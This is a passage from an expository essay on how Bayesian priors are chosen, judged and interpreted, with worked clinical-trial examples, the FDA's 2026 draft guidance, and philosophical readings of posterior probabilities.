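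How much the prior matters also depends on the observed result. If 40 of 75 patients recover, Beta(1,1), Beta(1/2,1/2) and Beta(0,0) all give a posterior mean of 0.53. If all 75 recover, Beta(1,1) gives a 53% probability that the recovery rate exceeds 99%, the Jeffreys prior Beta(1/2,1/2) gives 78%, and Beta(0,0) gives no proper posterior. The choice among the three therefore matters to an analyst who needs to distinguish a recovery rate of 99% from one of 99.9%.

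Choosing a prior after seeing the data seems to invite cheating. An analyst who gets an estimate of 0.3, decides it sounds right and then centres the prior on 0.3 counts the same data twice. One who thinks the estimate is too high and centres the prior on −0.3 avoids learning from the data. Gelman and colleagues agree that the practice is incoherent, but they argue that every model is an approximation, that building a careful prior is wasted effort when the data are decisive, and that analysts often learn from the data that their first model was too narrow.

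A subjectivist can accept the examples but reject the general lesson. Someone who really believes that sex ratios differ by about 0.1 points can use that prior with a survey of any size. The likelihood matters to the choice of prior only when the prior is a stand-in for beliefs nobody has worked out. Gelman and colleagues largely concede this, because they discuss only default priors and set aside analyses in which the prior literally states what a researcher knows. But the earlier objections to subjectivism suggest that most priors in large models are stand-ins.

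### Simulating data from the prior

If a prior makes sense only with a likelihood, we should examine the two together. In a prior predictive check, we draw parameter values from the prior, use the likelihood to simulate data from each draw, and compare the simulated data with what could plausibly happen. Gelman and colleagues ask, "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?"

Such checks can expose problems that no single parameter reveals. Suppose we predict whether patients recover from yes-or-no variables coded as −0.5 and 0.5, and give each coefficient a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.5. For one variable, this looks harmless:

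| Number of variables | Standard deviation of a patient's log-odds | Patients with a recovery probability below 1% or above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 4.0 | about 25% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 71% |

With 100 variables, the priors together imply, before any data are seen, that most patients' outcomes are nearly certain. Few doctors would accept that, though they might accept each coefficient's prior separately. The analyst can fix this by narrowing the priors as the number of variables grows.

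A similar check distinguishes two priors for the heterogeneity in a meta-analysis, both with a median of 1. Röver and colleagues calculated how far one trial's true odds ratio could be from the average. For 95% of trials, it is within a factor of about 25 under a half-normal prior and about 24,000 under a half-Cauchy prior. Some statisticians recommend the half-Cauchy because estimates based on it have good theoretical properties, so a prior can produce good estimates and still imply data that nobody would expect.

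Prior predictive checks make the regularisation view more disciplined, but they also reintroduce belief, because we have to know something about medicine to decide that a factor of 24,000 is absurd. Many priors produce plausible simulated data, so the checks do not identify a single correct one. They are good at rejecting bad priors, which formal rules such as Jeffreys's were never designed to do.

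### Good estimates from poor posteriors

A prior used only as a restraint might give a good estimate even if the rest of its posterior is not credible. The Cauchy prior for logistic regression is one example. Gelman and colleagues tested only the posterior mode in 2008, as they acknowledged. For the 20 voters the mode is a reasonable −4.0, but the full posterior gives a 38% probability to values below −10 and 4% to values below −100. A value of −100 would mean odds of about one in 10^43. In *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015) proved that when a single variable separates the outcomes by its sign, as here, the posterior mean does not exist, because the posterior's tail is so fat that the average is infinite. They recommend priors with thinner tails, such as the normal.

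The lasso has a deeper version of the problem. Suppose a laboratory measures 10,000 quantities once each, with errors of standard deviation 1, and nearly all the true values are zero. The usual penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior with a scale of 0.23. The lasso then sets every measurement within 4.3 of zero to exactly zero and moves the rest 4.3 closer to zero. If all the true values are zero, it has an 84% chance of estimating all 10,000 exactly.

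The full posterior from the same prior does much worse. For each quantity, it spreads probability over values that are typically about a third of a unit from zero. Over 10,000 quantities, these errors add up to a total distance (the square root of the sum of squares) of more than 30 from the truth, and the posterior gives almost no probability to anything closer. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, proved that this happens in general as the number of quantities grows, and called the full posterior "useless for uncertainty quantification".

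Their theorem covers the case of one measurement per quantity with every true value equal to zero, where a spread of a third of a unit is arguably tolerable for any single quantity. The posterior's failure is more serious for large values. If a true value is 8 and the measurement is also 8, the posterior is centred on 3.7, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 5.7. The lasso's estimate is off by the same 4.3, which adds little to the total error when few values are large, but it doesn't come with a 95% interval. *Nearly optimal Bayesian Shrinkage for High Dimensional Regression* (2017) reports that the lasso's posterior also fails in more general regressions.

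Castillo and colleagues explain that the Laplace prior must be narrow to push thousands of noise measurements to zero, but wide to allow for the few large values. The lasso avoids this conflict only because its penalty has a sharp corner at zero, which affects the mode but not the rest of the posterior. The lasso's success is therefore not evidence that the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution.

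A prior does better if it separates whether a quantity is zero from how large it is. For example, a spike-and-slab prior might give each quantity a 99% probability of being exactly zero and otherwise draw it from a normal curve with standard deviation 5. After a measurement of 0.5, the probability that the true value differs from zero is 0.2%. After a measurement of 8, the posterior is centred on 7.7, with an interval from 5.8 to 9.6. Castillo and colleagues proved that such priors, if they suitably favour few non-zero values, give both good estimates and sensible uncertainty under certain conditions on the data.

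This prior is also much closer to what a scientist in that laboratory might believe, which is that most of the quantities are zero and a few are large. The contrast with the Laplace prior is a reason to choose a prior that reflects real beliefs when the analyst wants intervals and probabilities as well as an estimate. However, the computer has to consider an enormous number of combinations of zero and non-zero values. *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* (2020) reviews a compromise that replaces the exact zeros with a very narrow Laplace curve and mixes it with a wide one. The resulting posterior mode is as accurate as the best possible methods in several standard problems, and the full posterior approaches the truth at nearly the best possible rate.

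## The pragmatic view: judging a prior by its results

On the pragmatic view, a prior is one part of a procedure that turns data into estimates, intervals or decisions. If the procedure performs well, the prior is acceptable, whether or not it describes anyone's beliefs. Castillo and colleagues defended spike-and-slab priors in this way, by proving that the resulting estimates come close to the truth.

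### Measuring performance

To find out how a procedure performs, statisticians suppose that the parameter has a particular value, work out what data repeated studies would produce, and apply the procedure to all of them. The main operating characteristics are:

- **Bias**, the average difference between the estimate and the true value. If ten patients receive a treatment with a true recovery rate of 50%, the pessimist's Beta(2,8) prior gives a posterior mean of 35% on average, so the bias is −15 percentage points.
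- **Mean squared error**, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value.
- **Coverage**, how often an interval contains the true value.
- **False-positive rate**, or Type I error rate, how often a study of a useless treatment concludes that it works.

The general way to judge a prior by its results is to calculate its expected loss. The analyst assigns a loss to each possible mistake and averages the losses over repeated studies. The hospital that required an 80% probability of benefit before adopting a treatment acted as if wrongly adopting one were four times as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

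This table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points) of four estimates from ten patients.

| True recovery rate | Observed proportion | Beta(1,1) | Beta(20,20) | Beta(2,8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.6 | 11.7 | 24.1 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 15.8 | 13.2 | 3.2 | 17.0 |
| 80% | 12.6 | 11.7 | 24.1 | 30.7 |

Each of the three priors does best at one of these rates. The observed proportion does best when the true rate is very close to 0 or 100%.

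### Priors built to give the right coverage

A pragmatist can also choose the desired performance first, then look for a prior that produces it. Consonni and colleagues define a matching prior as one whose posterior probabilities for certain regions equal their coverage, exactly or approximately. For a normal mean with known error, the flat prior matches exactly, because the 95% credible interval is the same as the 95% confidence interval.

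For a single parameter, the Jeffreys prior usually gives intervals whose coverage is close to their posterior probability. On the scale where that prior is flat, estimates are equally precise whatever the parameter's value, so the problem resembles estimating a normal mean. In smooth models for continuous data, the gap between a one-sided interval's posterior probability and its coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the Jeffreys prior, but only in proportion to 1/√n under most other priors.

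Small samples show why coverage matters. Suppose the true recovery rate is 10% and a study has ten patients. The usual textbook interval, the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contains the true rate in only 65% of such studies. It fails mainly when nobody recovers, because the interval then shrinks to zero. In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, Gelman and Hennig mention a remedy by Alan Agresti and Brent Coull, who replace the observed proportion y/n with (y+2)/(n+4). That raises coverage in this example to 93%, while the Jeffreys credible interval has 99% coverage. The formula (y+2)/(n+4) is also the posterior mean under a Beta(2,2) prior, but Agresti and Coull justified it by its coverage and by how easily students can learn it.

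Coverage alone is a weak test. Someone could ignore the data, report "anything from 0 to 100%" in 95% of studies and report no values in the rest. This procedure has exactly 95% coverage and is useless. A pragmatist therefore has to consider several measures and decide how much each one matters.

### Wald's theorem

In the 1940s Abraham Wald proved that, under certain conditions, every admissible statistical procedure is Bayesian for some prior or is a limit of Bayesian procedures. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure has an expected loss that is at least as low for every true value and lower for some.

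The idea is easiest to see when the recovery rate can only be 30% or 70%:

1. Plot each procedure as a point, with its expected loss at 30% on one axis and its expected loss at 70% on the other.
2. Choosing between two procedures at random gives any point on the line between them. The set of all achievable points therefore has no dents.
3. An admissible procedure lies on the lower left edge of this set. We can draw a straight line that touches the set there and has the whole set on its other side.
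4. This line consists of the points where w₁ × (loss at 30%) + w₂ × (loss at 70%) equals some constant, and neither weight is negative. The procedure therefore has the lowest possible weighted loss.

If we scale w₁ and w₂ to add up to one, they form a prior, and the procedure with the lowest loss averaged over a prior is the Bayesian one. So unless a statistician's procedure can be improved on everywhere, it is the Bayesian procedure for some prior, or comes as close as we like to such procedures, even if the statistician rejects priors.

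The theorem does not identify which prior to use. All three priors in the table give admissible estimates under squared error, and so does always answering 50%, which no other rule can beat if the rate is 50%. The theorem also can't separate the prior from how bad each kind of error is. Suppose one hospital thinks wrong adoption is four times as bad as wrong rejection, while a second thinks it is only twice as bad but starts with half the prior odds that the treatment works. The two hospitals will make the same decision for every possible set of data, so we cannot tell from their performance which prior either one holds.

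Performance can still rule out some priors. A flat prior on a normal mean is a limit of wider and wider normal priors, and it gives admissible estimates with one or two means. In 1956 the American statistician Charles Stein proved that its estimates are inadmissible with three or more means if the loss is the total squared error. He and Willard James later gave an estimator that shrinks all the measurements towards zero and has a lower expected error whatever the true means are. If ten means all equal zero and each measurement has an error variance of 1, the expected total squared error is 2, compared with 10 under the flat prior. This is a serious argument against the flat prior that requires no opinion about the means.

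### Averaging over an unknown truth

Usually, though, one procedure is better at some true values and worse at others, and nobody knows the true value. To choose between them, we can average each procedure's error over the possible values, but then we have to decide how much weight to give each value. Here are the typical errors again for the same ten patients, with three different weightings.

| Weighting of the true rates | Beta(1,1) | Beta(20,20) | Beta(2,8) |
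|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 11.8 | 23.2 | 21.8 |
| Beta(20,20) | 13.1 | 7.0 | 17.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 11.4 | 26.0 | 8.5 |

Each prior performs best when we average squared error over the possible parameter values using that prior as the weighting, because its posterior mean minimises that average. Choosing a prior by its average performance therefore requires choosing a weighting first, and that weighting is itself a prior.

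A pragmatist might avoid averages and choose the procedure with the smallest worst-case error. With n patients, that is the posterior mean under a Beta(√n/2, √n/2) prior. For ten patients this prior is about Beta(1.6, 1.6), and the typical error is 12.0 points whatever the true rate. But the prior changes with the size of the study, which makes no sense if it is meant to describe the treatment. For 1,000 patients it is about Beta(16, 16), with a typical error of 1.53 points everywhere. The observed proportion is slightly worse at a true rate of 50%, with an error of 1.58 points, but much better at 10%, with an error of 0.95. Few analysts would accept the larger error at 10% for the small improvement at 50% unless they thought rates near 50% especially likely.

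Another option is to publish the whole curve of errors and let readers judge which true values are plausible. That is honest, but readers then need prior knowledge. Where records of similar cases exist, they can supply the weighting, as in van Zwet and colleagues' work on the Cochrane trials. Gelman and Hennig also recognise the connection, describing the assumptions behind a restraint such as the lasso as either an implicit prior or an implicit set of problems for evaluating the method.

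### Gelman and Hennig's virtues

Gelman and Hennig conclude that statisticians should stop arguing about whether a method is subjective or objective. They would replace "objective" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjective" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. The 2017 published version adds investigation of stability, which means checking whether a conclusion holds under other reasonable choices and with new data. An analysis can have all of these virtues at once, whereas "subjective" and "objective" exclude each other.

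An analyst who sets the scale of a prior to 2.5 should connect the number to data or explain what desirable behaviour it gives the estimates, rather than defend it by saying "that is our belief". Gelman (2024) similarly argues in *Bayesian inference with informative priors is not inherently “subjective”* that choosing logistic regression as the model is already a judgement, and that setting its prior from background information is no more subjective.

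The philosopher Deborah Mayo distrusts arguments that start from the premise that every analysis involves choices. In *(Full) Excerpt of Excursion 4 Tour I* (2019), she borrows Ian Hacking's remark that if all flesh is grass, then kings are grass, but so is everyone else, and we have learned little about kings. She is right that choices can be unavoidable without being equally open to checking. Mayo also suggested to Gelman and Hennig that "objective" could mean the appropriate use of all the positive attributes they list. They answered that looser everyday uses of the word had done too much damage.

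Other statisticians doubted that the proposal would change much. *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"* (Celeux, Jewson and colleagues, 2017) collects several replies. In one, Christian Robert called the proposal far too idealistic, because most users of statistics either do not notice their assumptions or see no need to apologise for them. Gilles Celeux supported transparency but thought it hard to achieve in complex models, where even experts struggle to trace a prior's influence. Harry Crane, in the discussion printed with *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, feared that researchers would try to appear virtuous just as they now try to appear objective. Prasanta Bandyopadhyay objected that rejecting a badly fitting model and replacing it, a practice Gelman favours, conflicts with coherence.

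Sprenger (2017), in *Comment on “Beyond Subjective and Objective in Statistics”*, responded to that last objection by arguing that a prior expresses the beliefs an analyst would have if the statistical model were true. Since most models are probably false, analysts also need to check the model, and doing so does not contradict beliefs that were conditional on it.

The virtues help readers judge a prior, but they do not select one. Two analysts can be equally open about why they chose a Beta(2,8) and a Beta(20,20) prior, and a stability check will show only that their conclusions differ. Gelman and Hennig accept this, writing that sometimes the only possible consensus is that there are several legitimate points of view. Marc Vandemeulebroecke, a statistician at the drug company Novartis, raised a more practical difficulty. Drug developers must eventually confirm what they have learned using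 analyses they fixed in advance, so they cannot freely revise a prior after seeing the data.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs may go on sale, has to put these ideas into practice. In January 2026 it published a draft of *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which contains recommendations for companies and is not binding. In a conventional trial, a company must usually limit the false-positive rate to 2.5%, counting only false findings of benefit. In a Bayesian trial, success usually means that

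Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the required posterior probability.

The FDA describes three ways to choose a and c. A company can set c so that the false-positive rate stays at 2.5% (calibrating to the Type I error rate). This suits noninformative priors, and trials that use Bayesian methods to manage a complicated design rather than to combine sources of evidence. If the prior accurately summarises earlier evidence, the FDA can interpret the posterior probability directly and decide whether, say, a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough. The company can also choose the criteria by weighing benefits and risks, for example by minimising the expected loss from approving useless drugs and rejecting useful ones.

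Much can depend on the choice of prior. Suppose a trial will measure a drug's benefit with a standard error of 1, and an earlier trial of the same size found a benefit of 2. The company needs a 97.5% posterior probability that the drug's benefit is greater than zero.

| Prior | Estimate needed for success | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.96 | 2.5% |
| Sceptical: normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 2.77 | 0.3% |
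| Informative: the earlier trial in full (mean 2, standard deviation 1) | 0.77 | 22% |
| Half informative, half very wide (mean 0, standard deviation 10) | 1.23 | 11% |

If the FDA insisted on a 2.5% false-positive rate under every prior, the company would have to set c, the required probability, to 0.917 with the sceptical prior and 0.997 with the informative one. With either prior, the trial would then succeed exactly when the estimate exceeded 1.96. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, writes that the exact impact of calibrating Bayesian rules in this way is not clear. But it is clear for a trial with a single final analysis, where calibration removes the prior's influence on the decision and with it the benefit of using the earlier trial. In trials with several interim analyses, the prior can still affect when the trial stops.

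### When the FDA asks for control of false positives

The FDA therefore does not require this control when a company and the agency agree that an informative prior is justified. It also advises against using the false-positive rate to measure how much a prior contributes, because it makes little sense to judge a prior that assumes a benefit by what happens when there is none. This is a good argument if the earlier trial is relevant and its result is sound. But the 22% in the table still applies if the drug is useless. Van Zwet and colleagues found that a just-significant estimate typically overstates the effect by a factor of 1.7, which gives a regulator reason to worry about a prior centred on 2.

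The FDA asks companies to fix the prior in advance, justify it, and include unfavourable as well as favourable evidence. They should also repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and simulate what happens if the new data conflict with the old. Companies should usually discount the earlier evidence too. When a drug that already works in adults is tested in children, the adult results alone would often meet the success criterion, and could overwhelm whatever the children's trial found. The half-and-half prior in the table is one way to discount. If the new trial's estimate were −2, the full informative prior would pull it up to 0, but the half-and-half prior would pull it only to about −1.75.

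The FDA finds no single noninformative prior always preferable, and warns that such priors can put weight on unlikely values when the data contain little information about a parameter. Sceptical priors have not been standard in drug development, but the FDA suggests them where several related drugs have failed, or to protect against stopping a trial early because of a lucky result. Enthusiastic priors can similarly protect against abandoning a trial too soon.

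Informative priors are already in use. The main trial of Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria for recurrent *C. difficile* infection, formally incorporated data from an earlier placebo-controlled study. The FDA approved the product in 2022.

When the FDA drops the false-positive limit, it asks for performance averaged over a "design prior", the distribution from which simulations draw the true effects. This prior may differ from the one used in the analysis. One such measure of performance is the share of successful trials in which the drug works. Harrell points out in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* that a regulator wants to know the chance that a drug with a positive result doesn't work, whereas the false-positive rate is the chance of a positive result when the drug doesn't work.

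That second probability depends heavily on the design prior. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs in trials with 80% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate. If 100 of the drugs work, about 80 useful and 22 useless drugs succeed, so 22% of the successful drugs are useless. If 500 work, that share falls to 3%. The FDA recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones, which shows how much the answer depends on the prior but doesn't determine which prior is right.

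### Responses to the draft

The FDA invited comments on the draft guidance for 60 days before starting work on a final version. The guidance was still a draft when Clinical Leader published its newsletter *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* on 5 June 2026. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports broad support and many requests for detail. PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, warned that the documentation rules could discourage the use of even noninformative priors, which contain little information to justify. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization asked the FDA to say when calibration to the false-positive rate is expected and when it is optional. The American Academy of Pediatrics wanted companies to stop treating children as one group, since adult data may be more relevant to teenagers than to small children.

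The Biotechnology Innovation Organization's question matters most because the same trial can succeed or fail depending on the answer. The draft leaves much of that answer to discussions between each company and the agency.

In the medical journal *JAMA* in March 2026, Gelman and colleagues welcomed the FDA's willingness to drop the false-positive limit for informative priors. Because companies might choose favourable priors, they proposed that companies state the prior clearly and that readers be able to assess its influence on the result. They also thought the prior or the data model might need to be revised once the data arrive, which is in tension with the FDA's demand that companies fix both in advance. If revisions were allowed, a regulator would need to be able to tell whether a company was repairing a bad prior or rescuing a failed trial.

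## Whether the posterior takes its meaning from the prior

The FDA is more willing to interpret a posterior probability literally when the prior accurately summarises earlier evidence. This assumes that the meaning of a posterior probability depends on where the prior came from.

Röver and colleagues state the general claim: "the posterior inherits its meaning from the prior to some extent". They cite a 1976 paper in which Jaynes compared Bayesian intervals with confidence intervals. The claim is attractive because a short argument seems to prove it:

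1. Bayes' theorem only reweights the prior by the likelihood.
2. Reweighting a probability does not change what kind of probability it is.
3. The likelihood is a kind of probability that we can sensibly combine with the prior.
4. So the posterior is the same kind of probability as the prior.

The words "to some extent" are needed, because each premise has exceptions.

### One probability read four ways

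After seven recoveries in ten patients, the pessimist with the Beta(2,8) prior had a probability of 0.32 that the recovery rate exceeds one half. That prior could have come from several sources, and the arithmetic would be the same for each.

If the prior is a doctor's honest opinion, then 0.32 is the doctor's degree of belief, after the trial, that the long-run recovery rate exceeds one half. The doctor should therefore pay up to $32 for a ticket that pays $100 if it does. Sprenger (2017), in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, treats posteriors as a basis for decisions in this way. A company will stop developing a drug if it now thinks the drug is probably no better than a placebo. But nobody except the doctor has to accept the 0.32, and there is no guarantee that 32% of the things the doctor believes to degree 0.32 are true.

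Even for the doctor, calculating 0.32 does not by itself make it a belief. Bayes' theorem gives a conditional probability, which a subjectivist defines as the price, set before the trial, of a bet that is called off unless exactly seven patients recover. This is distinct from what the doctor believes after the trial, and Williamson and Goldstein (2015) stress in *Posterior Belief Assessment* that there is no formal connection between the two. The doctor may have learned something else in the meantime, or noticed that the prior was careless.

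Suppose instead that the doctor had no opinion, started from Bayes's flat prior and saw one recovery among eight earlier patients. This also gives Beta(2,8). An objective Bayesian who accepts the flat prior can then say that everyone who knows about all eighteen patients should assign a probability of 0.32. An analyst who still says 0.89 has left out eight patients. On this reading, we can criticise other people's probabilities, but only if reason requires Bayesian updating as well as the prior. With maximum entropy, the prior and updating can conflict, as they did for the loaded die.

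Suppose instead that 10,000 similar compounds have recovery rates that follow Beta(2,8). If we tested each on ten patients, about 104 would produce seven recoveries, and about 34 of those would have rates above one half. The posterior probability of 0.32 is then a share of real compounds, and further testing of them could show it to be wrong. Reweighting keeps this meaning because it amounts to counting within a subgroup, here the compounds with seven recoveries.

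Jaynes (1984), in *What's wrong with Bayesian methods?*, thought that many objections to Bayesian statistics came from confusing this reading with the previous ones. George Barnard had asked how data collected at a single value of a parameter could reveal the parameter's distribution. Jaynes answered that the width of the posterior shows which values our information leaves open, not how much the parameter varies. He compared testing such a distribution by experiments on the parameter to studying a boy's love for his dog by experimenting on the dog. So a doctor whose 0.32 expresses a state of knowledge cannot conclude from it that about a third of similar treatments work.

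Jaynes also wrote that he knew of no real problem in which anyone had used Bayes' theorem to find a frequency among cases with the same data. The work on the Cochrane trials now comes close. But, as he also warned, we may know something about this compound that isn't a frequency, such as that special circumstances rule out extreme rates. The 32% would then still be true of the 104 compounds but a poor guide to this one.

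Finally, suppose a hospital's statistician chose Beta(2,8) to stop small trials from looking too impressive. Then the hospital can only make claims about its procedure, because 0.32 is neither a belief nor a share of anything. If the hospital adopts a treatment whenever the posterior probability exceeds one half, it needs at least nine recoveries in ten patients. It will then adopt a treatment with a true rate of 50% about 1% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% only 38% of the time. The second premise fails here because the statistician justified the prior by its effect on decisions, and that justification does not carry over to each posterior probability after reweighting. The lasso is an extreme case, with good estimates but a poor posterior.

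The hospital's figures could still acquire a meaning later, from their track record. If the hospital keeps records and finds that about 32% of the treatments it scored near 0.32 had rates above one half, then the scores are calibrated, whatever the statistician had in mind.

### Odds of 39 to 1

A flat prior over all real numbers is not a probability distribution, so the posterior cannot take any of these kinds of meaning from it. Researchers still read the resulting posteriors as ordinary probabilities. Suppose a trial's estimate is 1.96 standard errors above zero, which is only just significant. Under a flat prior, the probability that the true effect is positive is 97.5%, or odds of 39 to 1. Gelman objects to flat priors because they turn such weak evidence into such strong odds.

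| Prior for the true effect, in standard errors | Probability of a positive effect | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 97.5% | 39 to 1 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 91.7% | 11 to 1 |
| The mixture fitted to the Cochrane trials | 93% | 13 to 1 |

With the normal prior, the posterior has a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so zero lies 1.39 standard deviations below the mean. The flat prior gives odds of 39 to 1 that the effect is positive. These odds are so high because the flat prior makes a true effect between 1,000 and 1,001 standard errors as likely as one between 0 and 1. Someone who bets at these odds risks $39 to win $1, and loses nearly $2 per bet on average if 93% of such effects are really positive.

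The 97.5% gets its meaning from how often the method is right, rather than from the prior. If we report "the effect is no lower than 1.96 standard errors below the estimate" in study after study, we will be right 97.5% of the time. Jaynes proved in 1976 that, for quantities that only shift or stretch the distribution of the data, the best confidence interval is identical to the Bayesian interval under a standard noninformative prior. Fraser, in *Is Bayes posterior just quick and dirty confidence?*, accordingly describes Bayes's prior as a weight function, and recalls Dennis Lindley's demonstration in 1958 that the two methods can give different results. They differ badly for the sum of a hundred squared means.

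Even where the match is exact, the 97.5% describes all the studies together, so it does not justify a bet on one study whose estimate we already know to be 1.96.

The normal prior is no better as a belief about a drug. Its scale is in units of the standard error, so quadrupling the number of patients in a trial would halve the size of the effects that are plausible under the prior. It makes more sense as a rough description of trials, since researchers tend to plan larger trials when they expect smaller effects.

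### What the likelihood has to mean

The likelihood looks like a chance, such as how often exactly seven of ten patients would recover if a treatment cures 70% of patients. If the prior is a belief, we need a reason to multiply the two together. The Principal Principle, the rule that beliefs should match known chances, provides one when the model describes real chances. But most models are simplifications, such as those that give every patient exactly the same chance of recovery.

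Jan Sprenger, adapting an idea of Ramsey's, answers that the likelihood is a conditional belief. If we suppose that the model is true and the rate is 70%, our degree of belief in seven recoveries should be 0.267, whether or not anybody believes the supposition. This explains why our three analysts agreed about the likelihood while disagreeing about everything else. It also means that the likelihood does not measure whether the supposition is a good one.

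If the supposition is known to be false, the prior is in trouble too. The philosopher Olav Vassend calls this the interpretive problem in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018). The rules of probability require us to give zero to anything we know is false, but scientists routinely spread a total probability of one over hypotheses that they know are all false. His example is an equation for the top wind speed Y of a tropical storm whose lowest pressure is X:

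Y = α(1010 − X)^n + error

The equation assumes physically impossible conditions, so no values of α and n make it true. Linguists who assign probabilities to language family trees similarly assume that languages split instantly and never influence each other afterwards.

De Finetti's approach avoids the problem for exchangeable patients, because their recovery rate is just a long-run proportion and the model describes the analyst's own expectations, but the approach doesn't help with the storms.

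Vassend prefers to keep the hypotheses and change what their probabilities mean. On his verisimilitude reading, the probability of a hypothesis is the probability that it is the closest to the truth of those under consideration. He rejects the more obvious repair, which is to give probabilities to statements such as "these values of α and n are the best available", because such a statement doesn't assign probabilities to data and so has no likelihood. For example, "30% is the best value for this coin" doesn't give a probability to every sequence of tosses, as "this coin lands heads 30% of the time" does.

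Closeness depends on what we want the hypothesis for. Suppose we approximate the storm curve by a straight line, and we know that wind speed changes slowly with pressure. A builder whose structure has to survive strong winds cares about a line's largest error, and can give certain steep lines a probability of zero. Someone who only wants a line that touches the true curve somewhere should favour steep lines, because they are more likely to cross it. The two people have the same information but rationally use different priors. In *Foundations of Bayesian Instrumentalism*, Vassend (2017) defends the broader view that a person's goals help determine which probabilities are rational for them.

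Sprenger instead reads the probability counterfactually, as how probable the hypothesis would be if one of the hypotheses in the set were true. Vassend adds that we should judge this by the possible worlds most similar to ours. He shows that any ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth can be turned into a ranking of worlds by similarity to ours, and vice versa, so on his account the two readings are equivalent.

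The ordinary likelihood has its own measure of closeness built in, which causes a problem here. Suppose the truth is the curve y = x² for x between 0 and 1, and we fit straight lines with normal errors. As data accumulate evenly over that range, the posterior concentrates on y = x − 1/6, the line with the smallest average squared error. But the builder wants the line with the smallest maximum error, y = x − 1/8, which is off by at most 1/8 rather than 1/6. The builder would therefore have to change the likelihood as well as the prior.

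Sprenger's reading, without the ranking of worlds, avoids this because it concerns only what would be probable if some line were true. But it also justifies less. A bet conditional on some line being true is called off once everyone agrees that no line is true.

Kass (2011), in *Statistical Inference*, treats every statistical conclusion, Bayesian or not, as conditional on assumptions. He places models, random variables and posterior probabilities in a "theoretical world" separate from the data. Suppose 49 measurements with a standard deviation of 1 average 10.2. With a very wide prior, the 95% interval runs from about 9.9 to 10.5. On Kass's reading, if the data were a random sample and the assumptions held, the probability that the mean lies in the interval would be 95%. The conclusion is useful as long as the theoretical world matches the real one well enough, and an analyst can report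 it without calling it a personal probability.

This is probably close to what most working statisticians mean. It suits Kass's example especially well because the prior there has almost no influence. In the ten-patient trial, though, Beta(2,8) gets half the weight, and a reader may reasonably ask what it has to match in the real world. That could be somebody's information or a population of treatments, so we still have to decide what the prior means.

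### Turning several posteriors into one judgement

Daniel Williamson, a statistician at the University of Exeter, and Michael Goldstein start from a subjectivist view. They wanted to estimate ocean temperatures from a computer model, which required a long list of assumptions. For example, they might have used a lognormal prior instead of a gamma one, and would have defended either. Because they didn't believe every probability they had written down, they treat the posterior as a model of the judgement they would reach after seeing the data, rather than simply as their belief.

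They connect the two with a principle called temporal sure preference. Under this principle, if you are certain now that you will later prefer one penalty to another, you should not prefer the other now. They derive from this that, if your conditional expectations are genuine, you should expect your later judgement to equal them on average, though it may differ in any particular case.

Their method is to run the analysis under several sets of assumptions that all seem reasonable. If G is the list of posterior means for a quantity y, the combined judgement is

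E[y] + Cov[y, G] Var[G]⁻¹ (G − E[G])

Williamson and Goldstein's method starts from what you expected y to be and adjusts that expectation according to how far the result of each analysis differs from what you expected. They prove that, in expected squared distance, the adjusted estimate is at least as close to the truth, and to your own later judgement, as the original analysis. You have to supply a mean and variance for y and for the data given y, and simulation can supply the rest. Averaging the models would require a probability that each one is true, and Williamson and Goldstein believe that none is.

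Suppose a doctor can't decide which of our three priors fits, but is willing to say that the recovery rate has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. After seven of ten patients recover, the three priors give posterior means of 0.67, 0.54 and 0.45. The doctor expected four recoveries, with a variance of 6, and the covariance between the rate and the number of recoveries is 0.4. The combined judgement is therefore 0.4 + (0.4/6) × 3 = 0.60.

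In this small example, the three analyses give no information beyond the count of recoveries, because each posterior mean rises linearly with that count. In the ocean problem, different assumptions can make the analyses respond to the data in different ways, and combining them can extract more information. In both cases, the answer takes its meaning from the mean and variance that the doctor or oceanographer believes, which are only a small part of a prior, and not from the full priors that produced the separate posteriors.

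### Posteriors without an ordinary prior or likelihood

Some statisticians now change Bayes' theorem itself. In *Post-Bayesian Beliefs*, Knoblauch (2026) lists three assumptions behind the usual posterior: the model contains the truth, the prior expresses real uncertainty about it, and a computer can calculate the posterior. He argues that in modern machine learning, a model as flexible as a neural network can meet the first assumption, but the other two fail because the network's weights get a standard normal prior that no expert chose and the computer can only roughly approximate the posterior.

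The mildest change is to raise the likelihood to a power λ. With λ = 1/2 and a flat prior, 7 recoveries in 10 count as 3.5 in 5, and the probability that the rate exceeds one half falls from 0.89 to 0.79. An analyst who distrusts the model might do this. The prior can still be a belief, but the posterior is no longer what that belief implies given the data.

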